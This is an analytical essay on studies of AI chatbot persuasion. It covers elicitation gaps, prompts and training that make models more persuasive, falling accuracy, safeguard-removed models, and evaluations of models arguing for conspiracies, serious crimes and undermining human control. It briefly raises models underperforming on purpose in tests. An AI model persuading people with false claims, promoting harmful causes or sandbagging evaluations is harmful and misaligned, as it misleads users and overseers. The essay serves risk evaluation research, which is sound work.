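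Much of this evidence concerns models that are now old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates come from people reading a single message. Three of those seven used GPT-3 texts of fewer than 200 words on health or propaganda topics, so the AI could not present many facts and answer objections as it did in the 2026 experiments. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several features together, single messages did worse than conversations by about half a standard deviation. But they fitted six coefficients to only 12 estimates, and they warn that the result may be due to chance. The meta-analysis is better read as evidence about earlier models than as a challenge to the later results.

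### Paid attention and willing participants

The newer experiments had unusually attentive audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. The unrestricted AI typically gave six replies of 294 words each in a conversation, nearly 1,800 words of argument in total. Few people would read that much unsolicited campaign text on their phones.

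None of these studies varied payment or distraction, so we can only guess how much less persuasive a model would be with unpaid or distracted readers. The restricted AI, which made about a third as many claims as the unrestricted version, gives a rough idea. It was 4.2 points less persuasive, out of about 14. If a distracted reader takes in a third of the claims, the effect per attempt might fall by a similar amount, in addition to the loss from people who never reply. But people who ask a chatbot for advice have their own reasons to read the answer, so paid attention may be a reasonable substitute for theirs in studies of a company that gives its assistant a hidden aim.

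Participants were also volunteers. A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper argued in the peer review file that people who choose to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments, and that cynicism and distraction would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The experiments therefore probably overstate what a campaign could do with people who did not volunteer. Hackenburg and colleagues reply in part that the AI's lead over human persuaders held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, and the AI could keep that lead even if both it and the human persuaders had smaller effects.

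Consent can also reduce the effect, because it tells participants that the model will try to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release on the election experiments, notes that participants knew this. Hölbling and colleagues describe a standard marketing theory, the persuasion knowledge model, in which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret the message. Shoppers or voters who think they are getting neutral advice would have less reason to resist. The election results could therefore understate how persuasive the same chatbot would be if its aim were hidden, but none of these experiments compared hidden and disclosed aims.

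### One conversation with one side

Most of the effects above come from surveys taken immediately after a single chat. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments responded, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier follow-ups of AI conversations, including one on conspiracy beliefs, had stopped at two months.

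The immediate result therefore overstates the AI's effect on an election ten months away by a factor of about seven. The overstatement is much smaller when people act at once. In a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. But a charity or a scammer keeps the money from the first decision, so how quickly the effect fades hardly matters for immediate payments.

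Repeated conversations could instead increase a model's influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues list them as a question for future work. Many of their participants had several conversations, but on different issues within each experiment, so the results cannot show whether a model persuades people further by returning to the same subject.

The participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, opponents would answer the claims, and both sides might have chatbots. Vargiu and Nai make this point about contrasting messages, and it suggests the experiments overstate effects in contested elections. The evidence for this is indirect. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics and found effects of more than 10 points, several times the effect on American voters' choice of president. They suggest that new facts had less effect in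 the presidential race because people had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Party loyalty could also explain the difference.

Opponents can also try to discredit the model itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, and a rival campaign would have good reason to encourage that perception. On subjects that nobody is campaigning about, such as which savings account to choose, users may never hear an opposing argument, so a one-sided experiment is closer to real life.

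### Knowing that the partner is an AI

Several studies suggest that knowing a machine wrote an argument does not make people trust it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view.

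People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many explained that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI and so became more open to what it said. Because the labels were random, the experiment shows that the belief itself made the model more persuasive. The evidence for Tomaino's explanation is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people argued back. Morning exercise is also a much less contentious subject than immigration or abortion.

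Tormala and Lu found a compatible result (Stanford University, 2025). People were more receptive to messages against their own position when told that an AI had written them, because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. In an earlier debate experiment with GPT-4, people who believed they were facing an AI also shifted their views more, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. That finding is weaker because participants formed the belief themselves, and some may have concluded that they were facing an AI because they found its arguments unusually good.

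If these results hold for politics, an experiment that tells participants they are talking to an AI will overstate the influence of a bot that passes as a person, at least in this respect. The election experiments told participants, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not, so their results might understate the influence of an openly labelled chatbot. The difference may be small, since a partner that produces 300 words in under a second is easy to recognise as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

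Tomaino's finding suggests another possible reason why the restricted AI did worse. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted AI, so some may have argued back as they would with a person, which could account for part of the 4.2-point loss. The number of claims still seems to account for more of it, because participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned.

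### Whether participants were only being polite

Participants who have just heard 14 minutes of argument for a policy can easily guess which way the researchers expect their second answer to move. Some may shift their answer that way without changing their minds. The control group gets no such hint, so any such compliance makes the measured effect larger than the real one.

Hackenburg and colleagues answer that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument that some of the change was genuine, but weaker evidence of how much. If genuine changes of mind do not grow over time, the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up are a lower limit on the genuine part of the original 12.9. Allowing for sampling error, that limit falls to 0.4. The other 11 points could have been real changes of opinion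 that faded, politeness that participants had no reason to repeat, or a mixture of the two.

Politeness is less of a problem for the comparison with human persuaders. Participants in both groups answered the same questions and could guess the same purpose, so politeness should have inflated both effects. It would explain the AI's lead only if the AI made people more eager to please than the human debaters did, perhaps by arguing more forcefully.

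The donation experiment offers another check on whether people were persuaded or only being polite, because complying cost them part of their bonus. But the researchers had only just given them that bonus, and donating to a children's charity is an easy way to look good. A stricter test would be a survey a few days after the conversation, run by another company with no visible connection to the experiment. People who had changed their minds would still give the new answer, but politeness would no longer be a reason to give it.

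## How better prompts and training change the measured effect

Another team could have measured a larger or smaller effect with the same models. An elicitation gap is hard to estimate because it requires comparison with a more determined effort that nobody has yet made. Researchers can, however, compare weaker and stronger efforts of their own, as Hackenburg and colleagues did on a large scale in a study published in *Science* in December 2025.

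"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" reports three experiments with UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025 and covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments randomly varied which model each participant talked to, which of eight prompts the model received, and whether it had information about the participant. The later experiments also randomly varied whether the model had post-training for persuasion. The newest models tested, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now old, but the comparisons between methods are still the most thorough available.

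The paper's total of 76,977 participants is the sum of the counts for its three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). The Decoder, a technology news site, rounds it to nearly 77,000, while Simon gives more than 42,000. The difference may be due to double counting, since the larger figure would count anyone who took part in two experiments twice.

### What each change was worth

| What the researchers changed | Difference in persuasive effect (points) |
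|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Open models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 |
| Commercial models: a second model picks the most persuasive reply | +0.6 |
| Open models: extra training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| The best of the eight prompts instead of the basic one | +2.3 |
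| Information about the participant | +0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.9 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | +3.6 |

The figure for computing power is an average across models of very different sizes. It is most reliable for the open models, which anyone can download and which the researchers prepared for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are both thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, 3.2 fewer than the March 2025 version. The two versions probably differed mainly in *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At the average rate in the table, a developer would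 need more than a hundred times as much computing power to gain 3.2 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their more successful method used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict which of several possible replies would shift the participant's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Testing the small model without this step would therefore have underestimated its effect by about a third. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues think the method could work better, because they only let it choose among replies written under the same prompt.

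Nobody knows how much more persuasive such training could make models when they talk to people. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to make even small models much better at persuading other language models. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether these simulated listeners had changed their minds in a reasonable way. A model trained like this could learn to exploit quirks of its simulated listener that people don't share.

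The prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence did best of the eight, which also included storytelling and appeals to what other people think. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Models that made more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions.

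Giving models information about the participant helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than a point to the persuasive effect. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes a long-running dispute about targeted messages, which work only if different groups respond differently to the same argument. A company that holds years of someone's conversations knows far more about that person than these models did, so it might still achieve a larger effect.

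Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message, and Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with the results of a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Part of the advantage may come from quantity, because conversations averaged seven turns, and one that long usually contains much more than 200 words of argument. The researchers surveyed some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That follow-up covered only the first experiment, before any persuasion training was added, so it is unclear whether the extra effect of such training lasts.

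### How much a basic prompt would have missed

Suppose a tester had given the models only the basic prompt and reported the average result. Using the study's figures:

| Method | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, average across models | 8.3 | 52% |
| Information prompt, average across models | 10.6 | 67% |
| Best combinations of model, prompt and training | 15.9 | 100% |

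The tester would have measured an effect of 8.3 points, about half of the best effect of 15.9 points, and missed the other 7.6. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, the best combinations had an effect of 26.5 points.

To find those combinations, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the effect of each condition, then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction without using the conversations it applied to, so a lucky result could not put its own conversation in the top 500. With only 500 conversations, the 15.9 could be off by a point or two.

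Only part of the 7.6 points is an elicitation gap in the strict sense, which concerns a single model. Changing the prompt accounts for 2.3 points. The other 5.3 come partly from choosing better models, since the average for the basic prompt includes small models that no serious campaign would use. For a strong model, a rough estimate of the gap is about 4 points, the difference between the 11.8 points that the newer GPT-4o averaged across prompts and the 15.9 points of the best combinations.

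How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Nearly doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the influence of the hypothetical campaign described earlier from 0.08 points per targeted person to about 0.15, which is still tiny. But a tester who wanted to know a model's maximum effect on someone who keeps talking to it would have underestimated that effect by almost half.

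### More persuasion, less accuracy

The most persuasive conditions also produced less accurate claims. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were rated accurate with other prompts, compared with 62% with the information prompt.

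In the best combinations, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was about six claims, with 16% inaccurate. A participant in one of the best conditions therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, the ones with more false claims were not more persuasive.

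The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the information strategy with newer models in their 2026 experiments, some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. Accuracy doesn't constrain a malicious user, but a company that wants to keep its customers' trust might give up some persuasiveness to avoid being caught in an error. The maximum effect in a test could therefore overstate the effect of that company's model.

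### The best prompt for one model can be the worst for another

A tester might now reasonably reach for the information prompt, since it won in 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried it on newer models. In their second experiment, in November 2025, chatbots argued against participants' existing views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The outcome was the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, compared with a group that had no such conversation:

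| Model | Basic prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the basic prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The estimates for GPT-5 are imprecise because they average over two issues and two sides, and the effects varied a lot among these. But an experiment three months earlier found the same pattern, with much smaller margins of error, for GPT-4.1, whose effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

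The models argued their assigned side in almost every conversation, so refusals cannot explain the difference. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the basic prompt stood out for suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions produced larger shifts. This doesn't show that the suggestions caused the shifts, because a chatbot may well suggest calling a representative only after the person has been persuaded. Citing sources and numbers was not clearly related to the size of the shift. That fits poorly with the earlier finding about checkable claims, although a chatbot can make many such claims without citing a source.

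A standard test prompt is a poor way for developers to compare models. A company that tested GPT-5 with the prompt recommended in the best published study would have measured little more than half the effect that a one-line instruction produced.

### Whether a plateau shows a ceiling

A developer who tries many prompts learns only which of those prompts works best. The effect measured with that prompt is a lower limit on the largest effect prompting could produce, because an untried prompt may work better. The developer could reply that the last few dozen attempts brought no improvement, so there is probably little left to find.

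This argument has some force if future users will draw on the same ideas as the developer. Suppose every prompt comes from the same pool and a tester can measure each one's effect exactly. Each prompt is then equally likely to be the best of all those tried. If *n* prompts have already been tried, and someone tries *m* more, the chance of finding a better one is

*m* / (*n* + *m*)

After someone has tried eight prompts, a ninth has a 1 in 9 chance of beating them all. If they try 100 more, the chance that at least one beats the first eight is 100 in 108, or 93%. After 1,000 prompts, another 100 would have only a 9% chance of producing a new best. A long and varied search is therefore some evidence that more of the same will not help, but a short search is hardly any. These figures give only the chance of an improvement, and the improvement itself could be very small.

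In practice, testers cannot measure each effect exactly, and testing on people is expensive. With the spread of answers assumed earlier, a tester needs about 3,500 people per prompt for a good chance of detecting a one-point difference. Searching over 100 prompts would take 350,000 people, more than four times as many as the 2025 study. A smaller search could easily miss a better prompt, and its results would level off because the test was too imprecise to detect further improvements. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test, and a plateau would then understate what it can do.

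More importantly, a determined user can change more than the prompt. The best of the eight prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues compared averaged 10.6 points, but they reached 15.9 by also varying the model and its training.

A new model can end a plateau too. Chen and colleagues' earlier study, which used an older Claude model, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In 2026 they reported that newer models did clearly better. On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The information strategy produced an effect of about 14 points in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, up from 10.6 in 2025. That comparison is looser because the later experiments covered only ten issues, which the human debaters had chosen.

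There are better reasons than a failed search to expect a ceiling on persuasion. In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication in which people's openness to persuasion has hard limits. Their 2026 results also suggest diminishing returns to information. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation but reduced its effect by only 4.2 points. If each tripling of claims adds about the same amount, another 4.2 points would take over 110 claims, or more than 5,000 words of argument in one chat, which few people would read. This suggests a practical limit for this method in one conversation, though a different method might not have the same limit.

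### What ethics keeps out of experiments

Some methods are missing from the search because no responsible researcher would use them. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the 2025 study. Its participants were consenting adults who knew they might talk to an AI and were debriefed afterwards. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible but not to fabricate evidence or deceive.

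| What researchers cannot ethically do | The nearest thing in these experiments | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Talk people into serious harm | Asking for part of a £1 bonus | How far people resist when the stakes are high |
| Target vulnerable people, such as someone in a mental health crisis | Adults who volunteer for online surveys | How much more easily a model could move them |
| Build a relationship over months in order to exploit it | One conversation, or a few on different issues | Whether trust multiplies the effect |
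| Deceive people and never tell them | Made-up facts, with an explanation afterwards | How long the effect lasts if nobody corrects it |

The rules allow some deception. Researchers hid a chatbot's aim in the e-book experiment described earlier, and the 2026 participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. Committees tend to accept this when the stakes are low and participants learn the truth afterwards. But telling participants that a chatbot was trying to persuade them may weaken the effect, since they might then discount what it said. If so, a follow-up survey would understate how long a real campaign's influence lasts, because a real campaign would not reveal its aim afterwards.

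These restrictions make it very hard for an experiment to set an upper limit on what a malicious user could achieve. With the same model, such a user can do everything the researchers did, and can also lie, choose vulnerable targets and spend months persuading them. No one knows how much better the results could be, and an ethical experiment cannot measure this directly.

Some of the missing conditions could make persuasion harder. People who give 20 pence to a children's charity may become very careful when a chatbot asks for their savings. An experiment with small stakes could therefore overstate a model's success at fraud, even though it leaves out the fraudster's best methods.

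Researchers can better estimate real-world risk by studying harmless versions of risky situations. For instance, they could test whether months of friendly conversation make people more willing to follow a chatbot's exercise advice, with the participants' consent and a doctor's supervision. This would show whether a long relationship increases influence, though people might be more careful with their money than with their exercise habits.

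Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 experiments. They withheld the rest partly to protect personal data, and partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train more persuasive models. This seems sensible, but it also means that independent researchers cannot use those conversations to find out how much further such training could go, while a rich company or a government could collect its own.

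### Harsher methods may not work better

Unethical persuasion methods are not necessarily more powerful than ethical ones. In the 2025 study, plain information was more persuasive than every psychological technique tested, and telling a model to invent facts did not help. The 2026 experiments give some further support. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Akbulut and colleagues also found that more manipulative behaviour did not consistently go with more success.

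This may be because pressure and flattery can make people suspicious, while many relevant facts give them something to agree with. If so, a malicious user who tells a model to manipulate people might do worse than one who asks it to explain the issue.

But the techniques that proved less persuasive than information were mild. Moral reframing and deep canvassing are respectable methods that campaigners use openly, and they had little time to work in a single chat with a stranger. Their weaker results are poor evidence about how well blackmail, or a romance scam that runs for months, would work.

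The advantage of information prompts also depends on the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, and in one experiment they raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Information prompts did relatively well at changing opinions but lost that advantage when the aim was to get people to act. A combination of strategies produced the most signatures. A scammer needs the victim to send money, so the prompt that changes opinions most in an experiment may not be the one that poses the most risk.

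## Refusals, safety training and versions of models without safeguards

The models in the policy and election experiments argued their assigned side almost every time, so safety training had little chance to affect the results. But if a developer has trained a model not to promote terrorism or dangerous falsehoods, a test of how well the model promotes them partly measures that training. A low score could mean that the model is unpersuasive, or only that its training kept it from making a full argument.

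Safety training can lower a score in three ways. The model may refuse outright, it may answer but argue for the other side, or it may comply with weak arguments and many caveats. Suppose a model moves people by 10 points when it argues as well as it can, but does something else in 20 of 100 conversations:

| What the model does in those 20 conversations | Effect in them (points) | Average over all 100 (points) | Does a count of refusals show it? | Does a count of attempts show it? |
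|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Argues for the other side, equally well | −10 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Argues for its own side at half strength | 5 | 9 | No | No |

Weak compliance lowers the score least in this example. But it could affect all 100 conversations. The average would then fall to 5 points, and readers could not tell why from either count.

Refusal counts may also become less informative as training changes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI models that give a harmless partial answer where earlier models would have refused. Such a model could refuse less often than its predecessor without being more likely to argue for something harmful.

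### Four experiments on conspiracy theories

The best evidence from human participants comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants then rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

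The experiments differed mainly in the model and its instructions. The first used a version of GPT-4o, now an old model, from which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had removed the safeguards. The second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards and, again, permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the models had to argue for the theory:

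| Model | Attempt rate | Change in belief (points) | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85.2% | +4.55 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

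The standard version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory as often as the version without safeguards, and the 1.7-point difference between their effects could easily be due to chance. Safety training therefore would not have explained a low score from this model, at least on this subject.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

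None of the experiments had a control group that chatted about something else, so the figures are changes from each group's own first ratings. Costello and colleagues assume that ratings would have barely changed without the persuasion, because they barely changed in such control groups in earlier studies. The difference between the two sides doesn't depend on that assumption. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a gap of 25.7. If everyone's belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the chatbot's effects would be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1, but the gap would still be 25.7.

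People's beliefs changed more than what they said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post it. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who said they would post in its favour rose by just under 9 percentage points with each model, and either rise could be due to chance. When models argued against the theory, the proportion fell by about 24 points. A rise in belief may therefore overstate how much an AI-promoted theory would spread, though people may not act as they predict.

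False beliefs were also easy to correct. A second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims immediately afterwards, and in the first two experiments belief ended 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. But because every misled participant received this correction, the experiments cannot show how long the first chatbot's effect would have lasted without it.

### How much of the loss came from not trying

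Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its persuasive effect from 11.9 points to 4.55, partly because it made no attempt to persuade in 14.8% of conversations. In those conversations, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average, because the model often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts.

If *x* is the average effect in the conversations where the model did try, then

4.55 = 0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4)

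The last term is −2.13, so 0.852*x* = 6.68 and *x* is about 7.8 points. This fits a direct comparison by Costello and colleagues, in which the truthful model's attempts had 64% of the standard model's effect.

Dividing 4.55 by the attempt rate would give 5.3 points, which is too low because it leaves out the effect of conversations without an attempt. The earlier formula for a campaign's influence leaves out the same effect, so both calculations need an extra term when a model may argue for the other side.

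The calculation also roughly divides the 7.35-point fall in the effect between two causes. About 4.1 points, from 11.9 to 7.8, came from weaker persuasion when the model tried to persuade, and the other 3.3 came from conversations in which it didn't try. By this arithmetic, the first cause mattered at least as much as the second, although Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the second.

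It is less clear why the attempts became weaker. The model made far fewer false claims, but that may not be the main reason, because the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points. The new prompt also told the model to balance accuracy against persuasion, which may have led it to add caveats or leave out its most suggestive arguments.

### Why the 7.8 points are not a clean estimate

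The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's side, but whether it tried to persuade depended on the theory and on the participant's own description of it, which opened the conversation. People's beliefs are also much easier to shift on some theories than on others. Across the four experiments, the gap between arguing for and against was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and 18.3 points for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base.

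If GPT-4o tended to avoid the theories with the least evidence behind them, the 7.8 points measure its effect on the more plausible ones. The 14.4-point drop may be large because the remaining theories were easy to refute. The labels are also imperfect because they depend on the model's first substantial reply, so a conversation that began as an attempt and then changed direction still counts as an attempt.

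Costello and colleagues partly dealt with this by working out, for each conversation, whether the model would also have complied if told to argue the opposite. Among conversations where it would have complied either way, the effect of promoting a theory was 3.1 points smaller than that of debunking one (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 6.12). This makes the two sides more comparable, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the model had promoted the theories it avoided.

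For the truthful version of GPT-4o, the missing attempts can't change the overall average much. The conversations with an attempt contribute 6.7 points to it, so the average would have been 6.7 if the model had also tried in the remaining conversations and achieved nothing. If it had moved the people in those conversations by 12 points, the average would have been 8.5.

The same approach fails for GPT-5.2 because it so rarely tried to promote the theory. If its refusals had no effect and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 20 points, its few attempts to promote it must also have lowered belief, by about 7 points. If those arguments instead lowered belief by 25 points, the attempts must have raised it by about 8. The experiment therefore shows what a user with this prompt would get from GPT-5.2, but almost nothing about how persuasive the model could be if it complied.

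The comparison between the standard and truthful versions has another weakness. Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for the two experiments, and the average age was about 59 in one and 48 in the other. This probably matters little, because age did not predict how much people changed their beliefs and the two versions were about equally good at debunking.

### Which subjects lead to refusals

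The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation by Kowal and colleagues tests whether a chatbot tries to persuade a simulated user, because researchers can't ethically test whether it could talk real people into murder. It has 600 statements, 100 in each of six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and serious crimes.

The simulated user's belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the model under test has three turns to argue for it. After each turn, an evaluator model labels whether the latest reply tries to persuade at all. Its labels matched the majority view of three human researchers on 84% of a sample of replies. A separate check identifies refusals.

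The models that Kowal and colleagues tested in 2025 all argued for the harmless statements. On serious crimes they varied widely, and removing the safeguards from GPT-4o made a large difference:

| Subject | Standard GPT-4o: attempts | Standard GPT-4o: refusals | Safeguards removed: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% | 100% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% | 93% |
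| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% | 99% |
| Torture | 91% | 9% | 100% |

The safeguards did not change how often the model attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories, but they nearly halved the attempt rate on mass murder. If attempts work equally well in both versions and conversations without an attempt have no effect, the version without safeguards would score almost twice as high on a persuasion test about mass murder.

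GPT-4o refused all 100 requests when Kowal and colleagues asked it directly for help with the crimes, but when they told it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. A developer who relied on ordinary safety tests of direct requests would have greatly underestimated how often the model attempted this persuasion.

The evaluation counts any attempt to persuade, so it does not distinguish weak compliance from strong. Kowal and colleagues also asked the evaluator to grade the degree of effort in each attempt, but it could not reliably distinguish fine differences. The measured rate also depends somewhat on the evaluator. When five different models judged the same GPT-4o conversations about serious crimes, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. In longer tests, attempts became less common as the conversation went on, so a first-turn rate may not hold for a long exchange.

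### Newer models have not all become safer

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation with models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for serious crimes less than 10% of the time. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, which earlier models had almost never refused.

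Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, argued for almost every crime in the test, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This reversed an earlier improvement. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) had reported that Google responded to the researchers' warnings and that Gemini 2.5's attempt rate on extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate also varied with its reasoning setting, from about 90% when the model reasoned little before answering to about 25% when it reasoned a lot. Removing two sentences from the prompt, including one that described the conversation as research, lowered the rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both reasoning settings. A published attempt rate may therefore apply only to the model version, prompt and settings tested.

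A model that refuses to promote crimes may still promote falsehoods. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious crimes, yet its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiment. A developer might reasonably treat the two subjects differently, since some conspiracy theories turn out to be true and people have legitimate reasons to hear the case for one. But as a result, refusals can have almost no effect on a model's persuasion score for one harmful subject and almost entirely determine its score for another.

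### When a strong persuader gets a low score

A single score can be misleading, as tests of more recent models show. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In most of the tests, the target was another model, GPT-4.1 mini.

Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first or second in four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but last or second to last in all three reliable tests of manipulation. Refusals explain much of its low ranking on manipulation. It refused every time to play a game in which it had to trick its partner into saying a secret word, and it refused nearly every conversation in which it had to play a con artist asking for money.

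GPT-5.6 Sol's suppression was harder to notice. In a test that asked for paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false answer, the model almost never refused directly, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim. When it did support the claim, it convinced its partner 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

If the corrections never convinced the partner of the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed in about 33% of all its paragraphs (36% × 91%). Someone who saw only that figure would probably think the model was a weak persuader. The 91% may overstate how persuasive the model is, though, because it may have supported the claims that were easiest to believe. Convincing GPT-4.1 mini also differs from convincing a person.

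Testers can score a refusal as zero or leave it out. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that scoring it as zero measures the model's performance as users encounter it, while leaving it out measures performance only when the model complies. The nine tests came from earlier work, including seven academic studies, five of which did not mention refusals.

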